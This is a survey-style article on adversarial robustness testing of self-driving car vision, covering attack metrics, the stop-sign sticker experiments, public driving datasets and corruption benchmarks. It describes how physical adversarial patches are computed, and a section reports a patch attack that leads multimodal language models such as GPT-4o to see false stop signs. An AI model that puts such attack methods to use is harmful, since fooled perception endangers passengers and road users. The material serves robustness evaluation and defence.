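# Public Driving Datasets as Benchmarks for the Adversarial Robustness of Autonomous-Vehicle Vision

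## Adversarial attacks on driving vision and how robustness is measured

Self-driving cars and driver-assistance systems use cameras, often together with radar or laser scanners (lidar). Their *perception* system turns this sensor data into objects, lanes, signs and free space, mostly using deep neural networks. Researchers compare these networks on public driving datasets such as KITTI, Cityscapes, nuScenes and the Waymo Open Dataset, which contain labeled scenes from ordinary roads. A network's score on such a dataset estimates how often it will be right on similar roads. But no attacker had tampered with those roads, so a network that scores well may still fail to recognize a stop sign that has stickers designed to fool it.

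An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model make a mistake. Many early examples were photographs with changes too faint for a person to notice. The *adversarial patch* is more practical on the road. It is a printed or rendered pattern that an attacker computes to cause mistakes, and it is confined to one area of the scene.

### What perception has to get right

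Object detection is the central task. A detector takes a whole image and returns boxes, each with a class (car, pedestrian, stop sign) and a confidence score. Tracking then follows the boxes from frame to frame. Boxes are too coarse for the road surface. Chi, Msahli and colleagues explain in their survey *Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems in the Physical World* that systems use segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel, for the drivable area and lane lines.

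Sign recognition usually takes two steps: finding the sign in the image and then identifying it. *Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Pavlitska, Lambing and Zöllner, 2023) gives two reasons why sign recognition attracts so much attack research. It depends on the camera alone, so lidar cannot correct a misreading, and altered signs are easy to print.

The effect of an attack depends on the task. An object detector may miss an object, misclassify it, or report one that is not there. A segmentation network may assign road pixels to another class, and a lane detector may mark a line where none exists. The planning software then uses the faulty output to choose a path. This does not always cause a crash, because the car processes many frames of the same sign, and some production cars keep a detected sign in memory until they have passed the place where it applies. The error rate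 per image therefore does not measure how often attacks would cause accidents.

### Average accuracy and worst-case accuracy

Let $f$ be a model that assigns a label to an image $x$, let $y$ be the correct label, and let $\mathcal{D}$ be the distribution of road scenes: all the pairs of image and label that the model might meet, weighted by how often they occur. The usual score is

$$A_{\text{avg}} = \mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[f(x)=y\big],$$

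where $\mathbb{P}$ is the probability of a correct answer on a pair drawn at random from $\mathcal{D}$. A test set estimates it by simple counting. Against an attacker the corresponding score is

$$A_{\text{worst}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\min_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\mathbf{1}\{f(x+\delta)=y\}\Big].$$

Here $\delta$ is the attacker's change to the image and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of changes the attacker can make. The symbol $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 if the statement in the braces is true and 0 otherwise, the minimum gives the result under the most harmful change, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over images. An image counts as correct only if no change in $\mathcal{S}$ makes the model err on it. The formula restates, in terms of accuracy, the worst-case risk from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017). That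 paper uses the model's loss, a number that grows as the answer gets worse, so it takes a maximum instead of a minimum.

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, write adversarial robustness slightly differently:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p<b}\ \mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[f(x+\delta)=y\big],$$

where $\|\delta\|_p$ is the size of the change, by a chosen measure $p$, and $b$ is a small budget for it. The minimum now stands outside the probability, so the attacker must settle on one change for all images instead of tailoring one to each. For the same set of changes this version can never give a lower accuracy than the formula with the minimum inside. A printed patch is closer to the single-change case, since once it hangs on a sign it is the same patch in every frame and for every passing car.

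A driving dataset supplies only a sample of $\mathcal{D}$, which is not enough to evaluate any of these worst-case scores. The set $\mathcal{S}$ comes from a *threat model*, a description of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. To estimate the minimum, an experimenter runs an attack algorithm and records the worst result it finds. Mądry and colleagues stress that a given attack may not have found the most harmful change. Measured accuracy under attack is thus an upper bound on the true worst-case accuracy, and a weak attack makes the model look more robust than it is. Evaluators therefore ask for *adaptive attacks*, newly designed against the particular model and defence.

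Fog, blur and sensor noise also lower accuracy, but nobody chooses them to defeat a particular model. Hendrycks and Dietterich call such degradations *corruptions* and score them with an average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\Big[\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[f(c(x))=y\big]\Big],$$

where $c$ is one corruption and $C$ is the whole collection, weighted by roughly how often each occurs in the world. Their benchmark, ImageNet-C, applies 15 types of corruption at five levels of severity to a standard set of labelled photographs. Resistance to corruptions and resistance to attacks can come apart. One defence against adversarial examples, which attackers had already got round, still made a classifier considerably steadier under ordinary disturbances in their tests. So a model can owe a good score in blur and noise to a method that does little against an attacker.

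### What the attacker can change, know and want

A *digital attack* changes image pixels after the camera has recorded them, while a *physical attack* changes the scene or the light beforehand. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World*, explain why an attack that works digitally may not work on the road. Digital changes often spread over the whole image, including the background, and are so faint that a camera has trouble capturing them. To alter pixels inside a moving car, an attacker would also need control of its camera or data line, whereas anyone can walk up to a road sign.

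A physical pattern has to keep working as the car approaches and the light changes. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) introduced the usual way to achieve this, *expectation over transformation*. Each step of the computation applies random rotations, noise, and changes in scale and lighting to the pattern, and adjusts it to mislead the model on average across these variations. The finished pattern then tends to work across the range of conditions sampled.

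This method produced a 3D-printed turtle that a standard image classifier labelled a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs from varied viewpoints. Making the attack work under a wider range of conditions generally requires a larger change to the object.

In a *white-box attack*, the attacker computes the change with full access to the target model. Carmakers keep their networks confidential, so an outsider is more likely to attempt a *transfer attack*, computing the change on an available model, often an open-source one, and trying it on the target. Transfer attacks usually succeed less often. On a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, a classifier that Mądry and colleagues had hardened by training it on attacked images kept 46% accuracy under their strongest white-box attack and more than 64% under transfer attacks. White-box accuracy is the pessimistic measure, while transfer accuracy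 depends on which model the attacker used to compute the change.

Attacks also differ in their goals. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) distinguishes targeted attacks, which aim for one particular wrong label, from untargeted attacks, which aim for any wrong label. Attacks on detectors can also either hide a real object, called a "hiding attack" in *Seeing isn't Believing* (2018), or make a false one appear, called an "appearing attack" in the same paper.

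In principle, hiding a stop sign from a detector takes more work than making it report a false one, because the attack must suppress every possible detection rather than produce just one. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) attacked YOLO v2, which divides the image into a 19-by-19 grid and proposes five boxes in each cell, or 1,805 in all. Their algorithm lowers the highest stop-sign probability among those boxes until it falls below the threshold for reporting an object.

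### Counting the failures

Scoring a detector first requires deciding which predicted boxes match real objects. The usual test is intersection over union, the area shared by the predicted and true boxes divided by the area they cover together. A match often requires a value of at least 0.5.

*Mean average precision* (mAP) is the usual accuracy score for object detectors. For each class, the evaluator sorts the detector's boxes by confidence and gradually lowers the confidence threshold. At each threshold, precision is the share of accepted boxes that match a real object, and recall is the share of real objects detected. Averaging precision over the range of recall gives the average precision for that class, and mAP is the mean over all classes. Combining misses and false alarms into one number makes it easy to rank detectors, but averaging over classes can obscure an attack's effect on one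 of them. If a patch lowers the average precision for stop signs from 0.8 to 0.4 and leaves the other nine classes of a ten-class benchmark unchanged, mAP drops by only 0.04.

Two simpler rates, both measured at a fixed confidence threshold, show the effect more directly. The *false negative rate* is the share of real objects that the detector misses. The *attack success rate* is the share of objects correctly recognised without the attack that the model fails to recognise correctly under it.

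Suppose a test set contains 1,000 signs. Without a patch, the detector finds 900 and misses 100, a false negative rate of 10%. With the patch, it loses 360 of the 900. The attack success rate is 360/900, or 40%, and the false negative rate rises to (100 + 360)/1,000, or 46%, provided the patch does not cause the detector to find any of the 100 signs it had missed. A weaker detector might find only 500 signs without the patch and lose 200 of those with it. The attack success rate is again 40%, but the false negative rate with the patch is 70%. The attack success rate isolates the effect of the patch, while the false negative rate also includes the signs the detector misses without an attack, which matter just as much to a passenger. Neither metric counts false signs that an attack makes the detector report.

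### The stop-sign stickers of 2017 and 2018

In 2016 Kurakin and colleagues printed adversarial images on paper, photographed them with a phone and found that many still misled a classifier. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) credits them with the first attack in the physical world. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues computed a set of black and white stickers that would look like graffiti on a real stop sign. Like Athalye's group, they averaged over many viewing conditions, but they included photographs of actual signs at different distances and angles because they thought synthetic transformations alone might miss physical effects.

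The researchers tested the stickers in two stages. In the stationary test, a camera photographed the sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle, between 5 and 40 feet away. In the drive-by test, a phone in a car filmed the approach from about 250 feet at up to 20 miles per hour, and they ran the classifier on every tenth frame. The classifier, a small network trained on American road signs, labelled the altered sign "Speed Limit 45" in all the stationary images and in 84.8% of the drive-by frames. An image counted only if the network had classified the clean sign correctly from the same distance and angle. This excluded errors that would have happened without the stickers.

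For these results, the experimenters cropped every image to the sign by hand before the network classified it. With a looser, partly random crop, the stickers produced the intended label about 70% of the time and a wrong label of any kind about 90% of the time.

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, objected to the cropping. They ran two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the images and videos from the sticker experiments, and both detected the altered signs about as well as real ones. They argued that no application needs to classify cropped signs. Cropping a sign and shrinking it to 32 by 32 pixels removes much of the effect of distance and angle. A detector has to place its own bounding box, which is rarely exact, and it also uses the sign's surroundings. They left open whether detectors could be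 fooled, and claimed only that nobody had yet shown it.

The test by Lu's group was also limited, because the stickers had been computed to fool a different, much smaller model. The group therefore observed a failed transfer attack, which is weak evidence about an attacker who targets the detector itself.

The following year, Eykholt's group computed new patterns against YOLO v2 directly and added shifts in the sign's position, size and perspective to the conditions they sampled. Outdoors, the detector failed to recognise the stop sign in 72.5% of video frames when a printed poster covered the whole sign, and in 63.5% with stickers. In the laboratory, both figures were about 85%. The same poster, designed for YOLO v2, worked against Faster R-CNN in 85.9% of the laboratory frames but only 40.2% of the outdoor ones. According to Pavlitska and colleagues, Lu's group also misled a detector in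 later work, but only with large and conspicuous changes to the sign.

These networks are long out of date and the percentages are only of historical interest, but the reasons they varied so widely still matter. Altered stop signs ranged from almost no effect to complete success depending on the model, the crop, where the test took place, and whether the attacker had computed the pattern for that model. A recorded driving image settles none of these factors. Simply pasting patterns onto such images helps little. *REAP* (Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2022) found across thousands of photographed signs that an attack's success in simple digital simulations poorly predicted its success under more realistic placement and lighting. Researchers must therefore add more to a set of recorded driving images before a score on it is evidence about an attacker.

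## The widely used public driving datasets and what they contain

Public driving datasets were designed for ordinary traffic, and the choices about what to record, what to label and how to score models limit the attacks that researchers can stage on the data.

### Datasets of general traffic

KITTI went online in March 2012 and is still in use. Its data was recorded in and around Karlsruhe, Germany, by a station wagon carrying colour and greyscale cameras, a laser scanner and satellite positioning. KITTI has separate benchmarks for several tasks, including depth estimation from paired cameras, 3D object detection and tracking. The object detection benchmark has 7,481 training images and 7,518 test images, with 80,256 labelled objects in all, according to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Kitti*.

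The labels in Cityscapes apply to pixels instead of boxes. *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues, 2016) describes 5,000 images with detailed outlines from 27 cities and 20,000 with coarser outlines from another 23 cities. Most of the cities are in Germany. A detailed image took more than an hour and a half to label and check. The team recorded from spring to autumn and avoided heavy rain and snow.

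Two crowdsourced collections cover a wider range of roads. Mapillary Vistas (2017) contains 25,000 street photographs from around the world, uploaded by users of the Mapillary platform. REAP renders its adversarial patches onto signs in these photographs. *BDD100K* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2018) contains 100,000 video clips of 40 seconds each, supplied by tens of thousands of American drivers and about half of them filmed at night. Its makers labelled the frame ten seconds into each clip for image tasks such as object detection, and also tagged the weather, the type of scene and the time of day.

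nuScenes added a fuller set of sensors: six cameras, five radars and a lidar, which together cover the whole surroundings of the car. Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019), in *nuScenes*, describe how they picked 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each by hand from 15 hours of driving in Boston and Singapore. They looked for heavy traffic, rare objects and dangerous situations. KITTI and Cityscapes have no night or rain scenes, whereas 19.4% of the labelled nuScenes frames show rain and 11.6% show night.

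The Waymo Open Dataset is about as long but has far more labels, because its annotators labelled ten frames a second instead of two. *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2019) reports 1,150 scenes from San Francisco, Phoenix and Mountain View, with about 12 million 3D boxes. The 150 test scenes come from areas that the training scenes do not cover. AdvScene reconstructs streets from Waymo recordings and tests patches in them.

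*Argoverse 2* (2023) covers perception and forecasting. According to *Trajectory Mamba* (2025), its forecasting part has 250,000 scenarios of 11 seconds each. A model receives the first five seconds of road users' movements as paths, not camera images, and predicts the next six seconds. This part of the dataset therefore cannot be used to test adversarial patches.

More recent releases focus on rare situations. *nuReasoning* (2026) is a dataset and benchmark for reasoning in rare, or "long-tail," driving situations. It cites WOD-E2E, a Waymo dataset of difficult long-tail scenes for end-to-end driving systems. NVIDIA's PhysicalAI-Autonomous-Vehicles dataset dates from 2025, according to the reference list of *OctoSense* (2026), a paper on robot perception. Rare scenes, like fog or blur, may confuse a model, but they are not deliberately designed to do so.

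The table also includes two single-task datasets, the Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset and CULane. IoU stands for intersection over union, and a dash marks a missing entry.

| Dataset | Year | Place | Size | Sensors | Labels | Main score | Test labels; licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI (object detection) | 2012 | Karlsruhe area | 14,999 images | Cameras, lidar, GPS | 2D and 3D boxes | Average precision | Withheld; CC BY-NC-SA 3.0 |
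| Cityscapes | 2016 | 50 cities, mostly German | 25,000 images | Stereo camera, GPS | Pixels; 30 classes, 19 scored | Mean IoU | Withheld |
| Mapillary Vistas | 2017 | Worldwide | 25,000 images | Users' cameras | Pixels; 152 classes | Mean IoU | Withheld for 5,000 images |
| CULane | 2017 | Beijing | 133,235 images | Camera | Four lane markings | F1 | – |
| BDD100K | 2018 | United States | 100,000 videos of 40 s | Drivers' cameras, GPS | Boxes, lanes, drivable area, pixels | Average precision (detection) | – |
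| nuScenes | 2019 | Boston, Singapore | 1,000 scenes of 20 s | 6 cameras, 5 radars, lidar, GPS | 3D boxes; 23 classes, 10 scored | nuScenes detection score | Leaderboard; CC BY-NC-SA 4.0 |
| Waymo Open Dataset | 2019 | San Francisco, Phoenix, Mountain View | 1,150 scenes of 20 s | 5 cameras, 5 lidars | 2D and 3D boxes; 4 classes | Average precision, with and without heading | Withheld |
| Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset | 2019 | Worldwide | 100,000 images | Users' cameras | Boxes; 313 sign classes | Average precision | Withheld; free for academic research |

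Withholding test labels prevents entrants from tuning a model to the answers, but it also makes attack research harder. KITTI's 7,518 test images come without labels, according to Voxel51's *KITTI* page. Entrants upload their predictions, and since July 2016 KITTI has accepted at most three submissions a month. A researcher who wants to count the real cars a patch has hidden needs the labels, and therefore has to use training or validation images. Validation images are better because a model usually recognises images it trained on more easily than new ones.

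KITTI and nuScenes both use Creative Commons licences that allow altered copies but prohibit commercial use. KITTI's licence also requires anyone who distributes an altered copy to do so under the same terms. A university group could therefore publish a version of KITTI with adversarial patches added, but a carmaker could not use it commercially.

### Datasets for signs and lanes

The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB) is a long-standing test for sign classifiers. *The Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset for Detection and Classification* (Ertler, Mislej and colleagues, 2019) reports that it has 39,210 publicly labelled signs in 43 classes. GTSRB has no bounding boxes in street scenes, so a model never has to find the sign before classifying it. Lu and colleagues objected that the stop-sign sticker experiments also skipped this step.

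The Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset, which Ertler's group built, covers both sign detection and classification. It has 52,453 fully labelled street images from all inhabited continents and 47,547 nearby images with partial, automatically generated labels. Its 313 classes distinguish between signs that mean the same thing but look different. The annotators also marked signs that are partly hidden or too unclear to classify, and labelled objects that only look like signs, such as stickers on cars and reflections, as "dummy". These dummies are the closest the dataset comes to deceptive objects, although nobody designed them to deceive a model. *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds another sign dataset and benchmark, and a field experiment.

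CULane, described in *Spatial As Deep* (2017), is a lane-detection dataset of frames from Beijing. Annotators drew up to four lane markings per frame as smooth curves, even where traffic hid the paint. Eight kinds of difficult scene make up 72.3% of the data. Later work, such as *Lane detection in complex scenes based on end-to-end neural network* (2020), compares models on CULane by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

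### What the official scores reward

Mean average precision is high when a detector finds many objects with few false alarms, but the score depends on what counts as finding an object. KITTI requires the predicted and true boxes to have an intersection over union of at least 0.7 for cars and 0.5 for pedestrians and cyclists. Caesar and colleagues argue that this rule is too harsh on camera-based detectors, which estimate distance poorly. If a detector places a pedestrian slightly too far away, the two boxes may not overlap at all. nuScenes therefore uses the distance between the box centres on the ground and averages the results over thresholds of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres.

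The matching rule also affects how successful an attack appears. Suppose a patch makes a detector place a pedestrian 1.5 metres behind their true position. Under the overlap rule, this counts as a miss. Under the nuScenes rule, it counts as a miss at the two smaller thresholds but as a detection at the two larger ones, so the same patch would produce a smaller loss of accuracy.

The main nuScenes metric, the *nuScenes detection score* (NDS), combines mean average precision with five measures of how well the detector describes the objects it finds:

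$$\text{NDS}=\frac{1}{10}\Big[5\,\text{mAP}+\sum_{i=1}^{5}\big(1-\min(1,e_i)\big)\Big].$$

The terms $e_1$ to $e_5$ are the average errors in position, size, orientation, velocity and attributes, such as whether a pedestrian is sitting or standing. The formula caps each error at 1, so a very large error lowers the score no more than a moderately large one.

Caesar's group compared a lidar detector, PointPillars, with a camera detector, MonoDIS. The two detectors had almost the same mean average precision, at 30.5% and 30.4% respectively. The five errors for PointPillars were 0.52, 0.29, 0.50, 0.32 and 0.37, so the sum in the formula is 3.00 and the detector's NDS is (1.525 + 3.00)/10, or 45.3%. MonoDIS had an average velocity error of 1.55 metres per second, so its velocity term is zero. Its sum is 2.32 and its NDS is 38.4%.

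This makes NDS a poor measure of attacks that hide objects. The evaluator computes the five errors only for objects that the detector has found, so they exclude any car that a patch hides. If a patch lowers mean average precision from 50% to 30% and the errors on the remaining objects stay the same, NDS falls by only 10 percentage points. The five errors are more useful for attacks that shift an object or make a parked car seem to move, which may barely change mean average precision.

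Waymo similarly adds a version of average precision that gives less credit to a detection whose heading is wrong. A detector gets little credit for finding a car if it predicts that the car is facing the opposite way.

For pixel labels, the usual metric is mean intersection over union. For each class, the evaluator counts the correctly labelled pixels (true positives, $TP$), the pixels wrongly assigned to the class (false positives, $FP$) and the pixels of the class that the model missed (false negatives, $FN$). The score for the class is

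$$\text{IoU}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP+FN},$$

with all pixels of the test set counted together, and the final score is the average over classes. Cordts and colleagues point out that large objects dominate it. Suppose the pedestrians in a test set cover a million pixels: 20 people close to the camera take up 45,000 pixels each, and 50 people further away take up 2,000 each. An attack that erases all 50 distant people, and changes nothing else, lowers the pedestrian score from 100% to only 90%.

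Cityscapes has a second score that corrects for this. It weights each pixel by the average size of objects in the class divided by the size of the pixel's object, so that every person counts equally. In the example, this score would drop to 20/70, or 29%. An attack study that reports only the first score can make a dangerous attack look minor.

Each of these scores measures average performance on images that the dataset's makers fixed in advance, so none of them measures performance under attack. Many researchers run the official scoring code on patched images, but the results then depend on which patches they choose, and the official rules do not cover that choice.

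### What attack studies need and the recordings lack

The recordings contain no attacked objects, so researchers have to add them afterwards. Doing this realistically requires information that the datasets' makers had little reason to collect.

One missing detail is the physical size of signs. A printed patch is measured in centimetres, but a patch in an image is measured in pixels. The width of an object in pixels is roughly $w = FW/Z$, where $W$ is its real width, $Z$ its distance from the camera and $F$ the camera's focal length in pixels. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a sign 75 centimetres wide is 50 pixels wide at a distance of 30 metres. A patch drawn 30 pixels wide on that sign would have to be printed 45 centimetres wide. Unless the distance or the sign's size is known, a researcher can't tell whether a patch in a photograph corresponds to a small sticker or a poster.

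Waymo comes closest to supplying this. Its lidar labels include 3.2 million 3D boxes around about 23,000 separately tracked signs, and they give each box's position and dimensions. Software that comes with the dataset projects these boxes into the camera images, where the annotators drew no sign boxes. With Cityscapes, researchers can instead estimate distance using images from its paired cameras.

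Waymo labels both stop signs and parking signs simply as "sign". Testing whether an attack can make a model misread one speed limit as another requires finer classes. The Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset has these classes but lacks measured dimensions, while Mapillary Vistas distinguishes only the front of a sign from the back. Researchers who need both the size and the meaning of a sign must add one of them by hand or estimate it.

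Lighting is harder to recover. The colour of a printed patch in an image depends on the sunlight, the reflectivity of the sign and the camera's processing. BDD100K has tags for weather and time of day, which researchers can use to sort the images, but it has no measurements of the light falling on a sign. Waymo's lidar data include the strength of each returned pulse, which depends partly on how the surface reflects light at the laser's wavelength rather than at visible wavelengths.

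Cityscapes has unusually detailed images, with 16 bits per pixel recorded in proportion to the incoming light. Most models use the 8-bit versions instead, and Cordts's group adjusted the brightness curve of each 8-bit image separately to make labelling easier. The same ink would therefore have different pixel values in two of these 8-bit images, even under identical light.

Lighting also affects a detector's accuracy without any attack. When Yu and colleagues trained a detector only on BDD100K's daytime images, its average precision was 30.6% on other daytime images and 23.6% on non-daytime images. A nighttime test of adversarial patches therefore also needs to measure accuracy on unpatched signs at night, to separate the patch's effect from that of darkness.

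The best comparison would show the same sign from the same spot, first clean and then patched. Several datasets show one sign repeatedly, but not under these controlled conditions. GTSRB includes sequences of the same sign, Waymo tracks signs from frame to frame, and Mapillary's partially labelled images link neighbouring photographs of one sign. Ithaca365, which *OctoSense* cites, covers repeated drives in difficult weather. In all of these datasets, distance, angle, light and traffic may change together, so researchers cannot use them to isolate the effect of any one condition.

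A recorded scene also doesn't respond to the car. If a patched sign makes the software brake, the next frame still shows the view from a car that kept going. nuScenes includes steering angles and speeds, and BDD100K includes GPS tracks, but these describe what the human driver did. nuPlan, another benchmark that *nuReasoning* cites, is a *closed-loop test*, in which the system's driving decisions change what happens next, but it evaluates planning, not the camera-based recognition that a patch attacks.

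### How accurate the labels are

Label errors limit how small a difference between two attacks can be and still be meaningful. The most detailed figures come from Ertler and colleagues, who had a second annotator recheck about 5,000 images with 26,000 signs. Only 0.5% of the boxes needed correction. The first annotators had missed 0.89% of the signs (212, mostly very small), and 2.45% of their boxes contained no real sign. Another person could still reject false signs in the later classification step, so the rate of false signs is probably lower in the finished dataset.

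The makers of Cityscapes, Waymo and KITTI checked their own labels. For Cityscapes, two annotators independently labelled the same 30 images and agreed on 96% of pixels, or 98% after leaving out areas that either had marked as unclear. The coarse labels matched the detailed ones on 97% of the pixels they covered. Two people can make the same mistake, so agreement doesn't prove that the labels are correct. Sun and colleagues describe several rounds of checking for Waymo, and KITTI's public change log records a number of corrections, including bugs in the road labels that its makers fixed in 2015, but neither source gives an error rate.

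Errors of this size matter little when a patch hides half of all signs, but they could decide the ranking of two patches whose results differ by one percentage point. The choice of metric can also reduce their effect. If an annotator has labeled an advertisement as a traffic sign, a good detector will ignore it with or without a patch. The false negative rate counts this as a missed sign in both cases, while the attack success rate excludes it.

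### How attack papers build their own test sets

Since the datasets have no official attack test, each research group makes its own. For *PhysPatch*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2025) attacked multimodal language models, which accept images as well as text and can describe a driving scene or suggest what to do. They took the first frame of each of the 1,000 nuScenes scenes and removed those that contained a stop sign, because one aim was to make a model report a stop sign where there was none. This left 992 images, and other targets would leave a different number.

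The researchers used the language model GPT-4o to suggest a plausible place for the patch in each image. They then used openly available image models to create a transfer attack, which succeeded on 40.3% of the images against GPT-4o, 26.1% against GPT-4.1 and 14.5% against Claude Sonnet 4. Newer models have replaced these, which date from 2024 and 2025, but the way the group built the test set is still instructive.

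Using one frame from each of 992 scenes gives much more variety than using 992 frames from a few videos, because neighbouring video frames are nearly identical. If each scene counts as an independent trial, the sampling error on the 40.3% figure is only about three percentage points either way. However, the test doesn't measure whether a patch keeps working as the car approaches. A patch that works in the first frame might fail two seconds later, and testing on the other 20 seconds or so of each recording could have revealed this.

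The experiment also made little use of nuScenes's distinctive features. It did not need the 3D boxes, the official detection score or the lidar, because it measured success by how closely a model's answer resembled the intended false description. For the results on recorded frames, the researchers inserted the patches digitally, although the title calls them "physically realizable" and the algorithm favours places where someone could put up a print.

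In *UniAda*, Zhang, Keung and colleagues (2026) used 14 city driving videos from three collections of real driving (KITTI, Udacity and Dave) and the simulated dataset Carla100. They attacked three networks that turn camera images directly into steering and speed commands. With full access to each network, they computed one faint change to the pixels for a whole video and measured how far the network's commands moved from those it gave on the clean video. The average steering error was 29.2 degrees for one network and 3.54 degrees for another.

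Zhang's group also reports success rates, counting an image as a success when the steering error exceeds a threshold. At 3.5 degrees, the attack, which had full access to the network, succeeded on 96.3% of images. That figure is not comparable to the 40.3% from *PhysPatch*, which is the share of images on which a language model of unknown design described a sign that was not there. The 96.3% also depends on the threshold, and a higher one would lower it without any change to the attack.

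A third paper, *SwitchPatch* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), defines success in still more ways. Its patch is meant to stay harmless until a trigger appears, such as coloured light or a nearby traffic cone. The paper lists five goals: changing a sign's class, hiding an object, making a false one appear, making an obstacle seem further away, and making an obstacle seem closer. Its tests cover image models, simulation and a small ground vehicle. An attack that always fools the model would count as a failure, because the patch must do nothing when the trigger is absent.

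Using the same dataset would not by itself make such results comparable, because two groups could both take the first frames of nuScenes but attack different models, use patches of different sizes and define success differently. Comparisons within one paper are safer. Guo and colleagues ran eight other attack methods on their frames, and the best reached 34.3% against GPT-4o. The six-point gap between that result and their own method's is informative because the frames and the model were the same, although they also chose the test for their own attack.

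In their survey *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, Gupta and Passerone (2026) note the lack of a common standard and propose, as a direction for future research, a framework of datasets, metrics and test procedures for measuring robustness.

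## Corruptions and computed attacks applied to nuScenes and Cityscapes

The easiest way to turn a public dataset into a robustness test is to alter its images and keep its labels. Adding fog to a photograph doesn't move the cars in it, so the original bounding boxes still apply and researchers don't have to collect or label new data. They can either apply corruptions, such as fog and blur, or compute changes that make a particular model fail. Researchers have run both kinds of test on nuScenes, using some of the same models, so they can check whether a model that does well on one also does well on the other.

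### RoboBEV

Many recent driving models combine the images from all of a car's cameras into one overhead map of its surroundings, called a *bird's-eye view* (BEV), and detect objects on that map. *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2024) presents RoboBEV, a benchmark of how robust such models are to corruptions. The benchmark applies eight corruptions to the nuScenes validation images, each at easy, moderate and hard levels. This produces 24 altered copies of every original, or 866,736 images in total.

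Four of the corruptions imitate light and weather: brightness, darkness, fog and snow. Motion blur and colour quantization, which reduces the number of distinct colours, imitate faults in the recorded image. The other two remove images. Depending on the level, "camera crash" switches off two, four or five of the six cameras, and "frame lost" drops frames with a probability of 2/6, 4/6 or 5/6. The researchers chose levels that make detection harder without ruining it, but an attacker would have no reason to limit the damage.

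RoboBEV has two summary scores, both based on the nuScenes detection score (NDS). The *corruption error* compares a detector with a baseline detector, DETR3D. For corruption $i$ at severity level $l$,

$$\text{CE}_i=\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{3}(1-\text{NDS}_{i,l})}{\sum_{l=1}^{3}(1-\text{NDS}^{\text{DETR3D}}_{i,l})},$$

and the mean corruption error (mCE) is the average over the eight corruptions. A value below 100% means that the detector does better than DETR3D on corrupted images. The *resilience rate* compares a detector with its own score on clean images:

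$$\text{RR}_i=\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{3}\text{NDS}_{i,l}}{3\times\text{NDS}_{\text{clean}}}.$$

The mean resilience rate (mRR) is the resilience rate averaged over the corruptions. Multiplying a detector's clean score by its mRR gives its average score on corrupted images. The table includes this average for seven of the camera-only detectors.

| Detector | Clean NDS | Average corrupted NDS | mRR | mCE | Lowest resilience rate |
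|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | 42.2% | 29.9% | 70.8% | 100.0% | 45.3% (snow) |
| PolarFormer (r101) | 46.0% | 32.6% | 70.9% | 96.1% | 50.1% (snow) |
| BEVFormer (base) | 51.7% | 31.3% | 60.4% | 98.0% | 35.9% (snow) |
| SOLOFusion (fusion) | 53.8% | 34.7% | 64.5% | 92.9% | 25.6% (snow) |
| Sparse4D (r101) | 54.4% | 29.9% | 55.0% | 100.0% | 41.5% (snow) |
| BEVDet (r50) | 37.7% | 19.5% | 51.8% | 115.1% | 16.6% (snow) |
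| BEVerse (swin-t) | 46.7% | 22.7% | 48.6% | 110.7% | 12.7% (darkness) |

Sparse4D is 12 percentage points ahead of DETR3D on clean images, but the two are level on corrupted images. BEVerse keeps nearly half its score on average across corruptions but only about an eighth in the dark, so an average score can hide a serious weakness even on a benchmark of ordinary degradations.

The resilience rate can also make a poor detector look robust, because its score has less room to fall. A small version of BEVFormer that uses no earlier frames has the highest mRR in the benchmark, 76.9%, but scores only 26.2% on clean images. Its mCE of 114.4% means that it performs worse than DETR3D on corrupted images.

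Adding lidar largely removes the problem when only the camera images are corrupted. BEVFusion, which combines both sensors, scores 71.4% on clean data and 67.9% with darkened images. The lidar-only version scores 69.3%, so adding the darkened images is worse than using lidar alone.

KITTI-C and Waymo-C, corrupted versions of KITTI and the Waymo Open Dataset, follow the same approach. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models with Respect to Common Corruptions* (2020) tested segmentation networks, which label each pixel in an image, on almost 400,000 corrupted images made from Cityscapes and two general photograph collections.

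### Computed attacks on nuScenes

The corruptions in RoboBEV are the same for every model. A computed attack instead uses the model's own gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to increase the model's loss. The simplest version, the *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM), takes a single step:

$$x'=x+\epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x)\big),$$

where $L$ is the loss and $\epsilon$ is the most that any pixel value may change. *Projected gradient descent* (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size $\alpha$:

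$$x_{t+1}=\Pi\Big(x_t+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x_t)\big)\Big).$$

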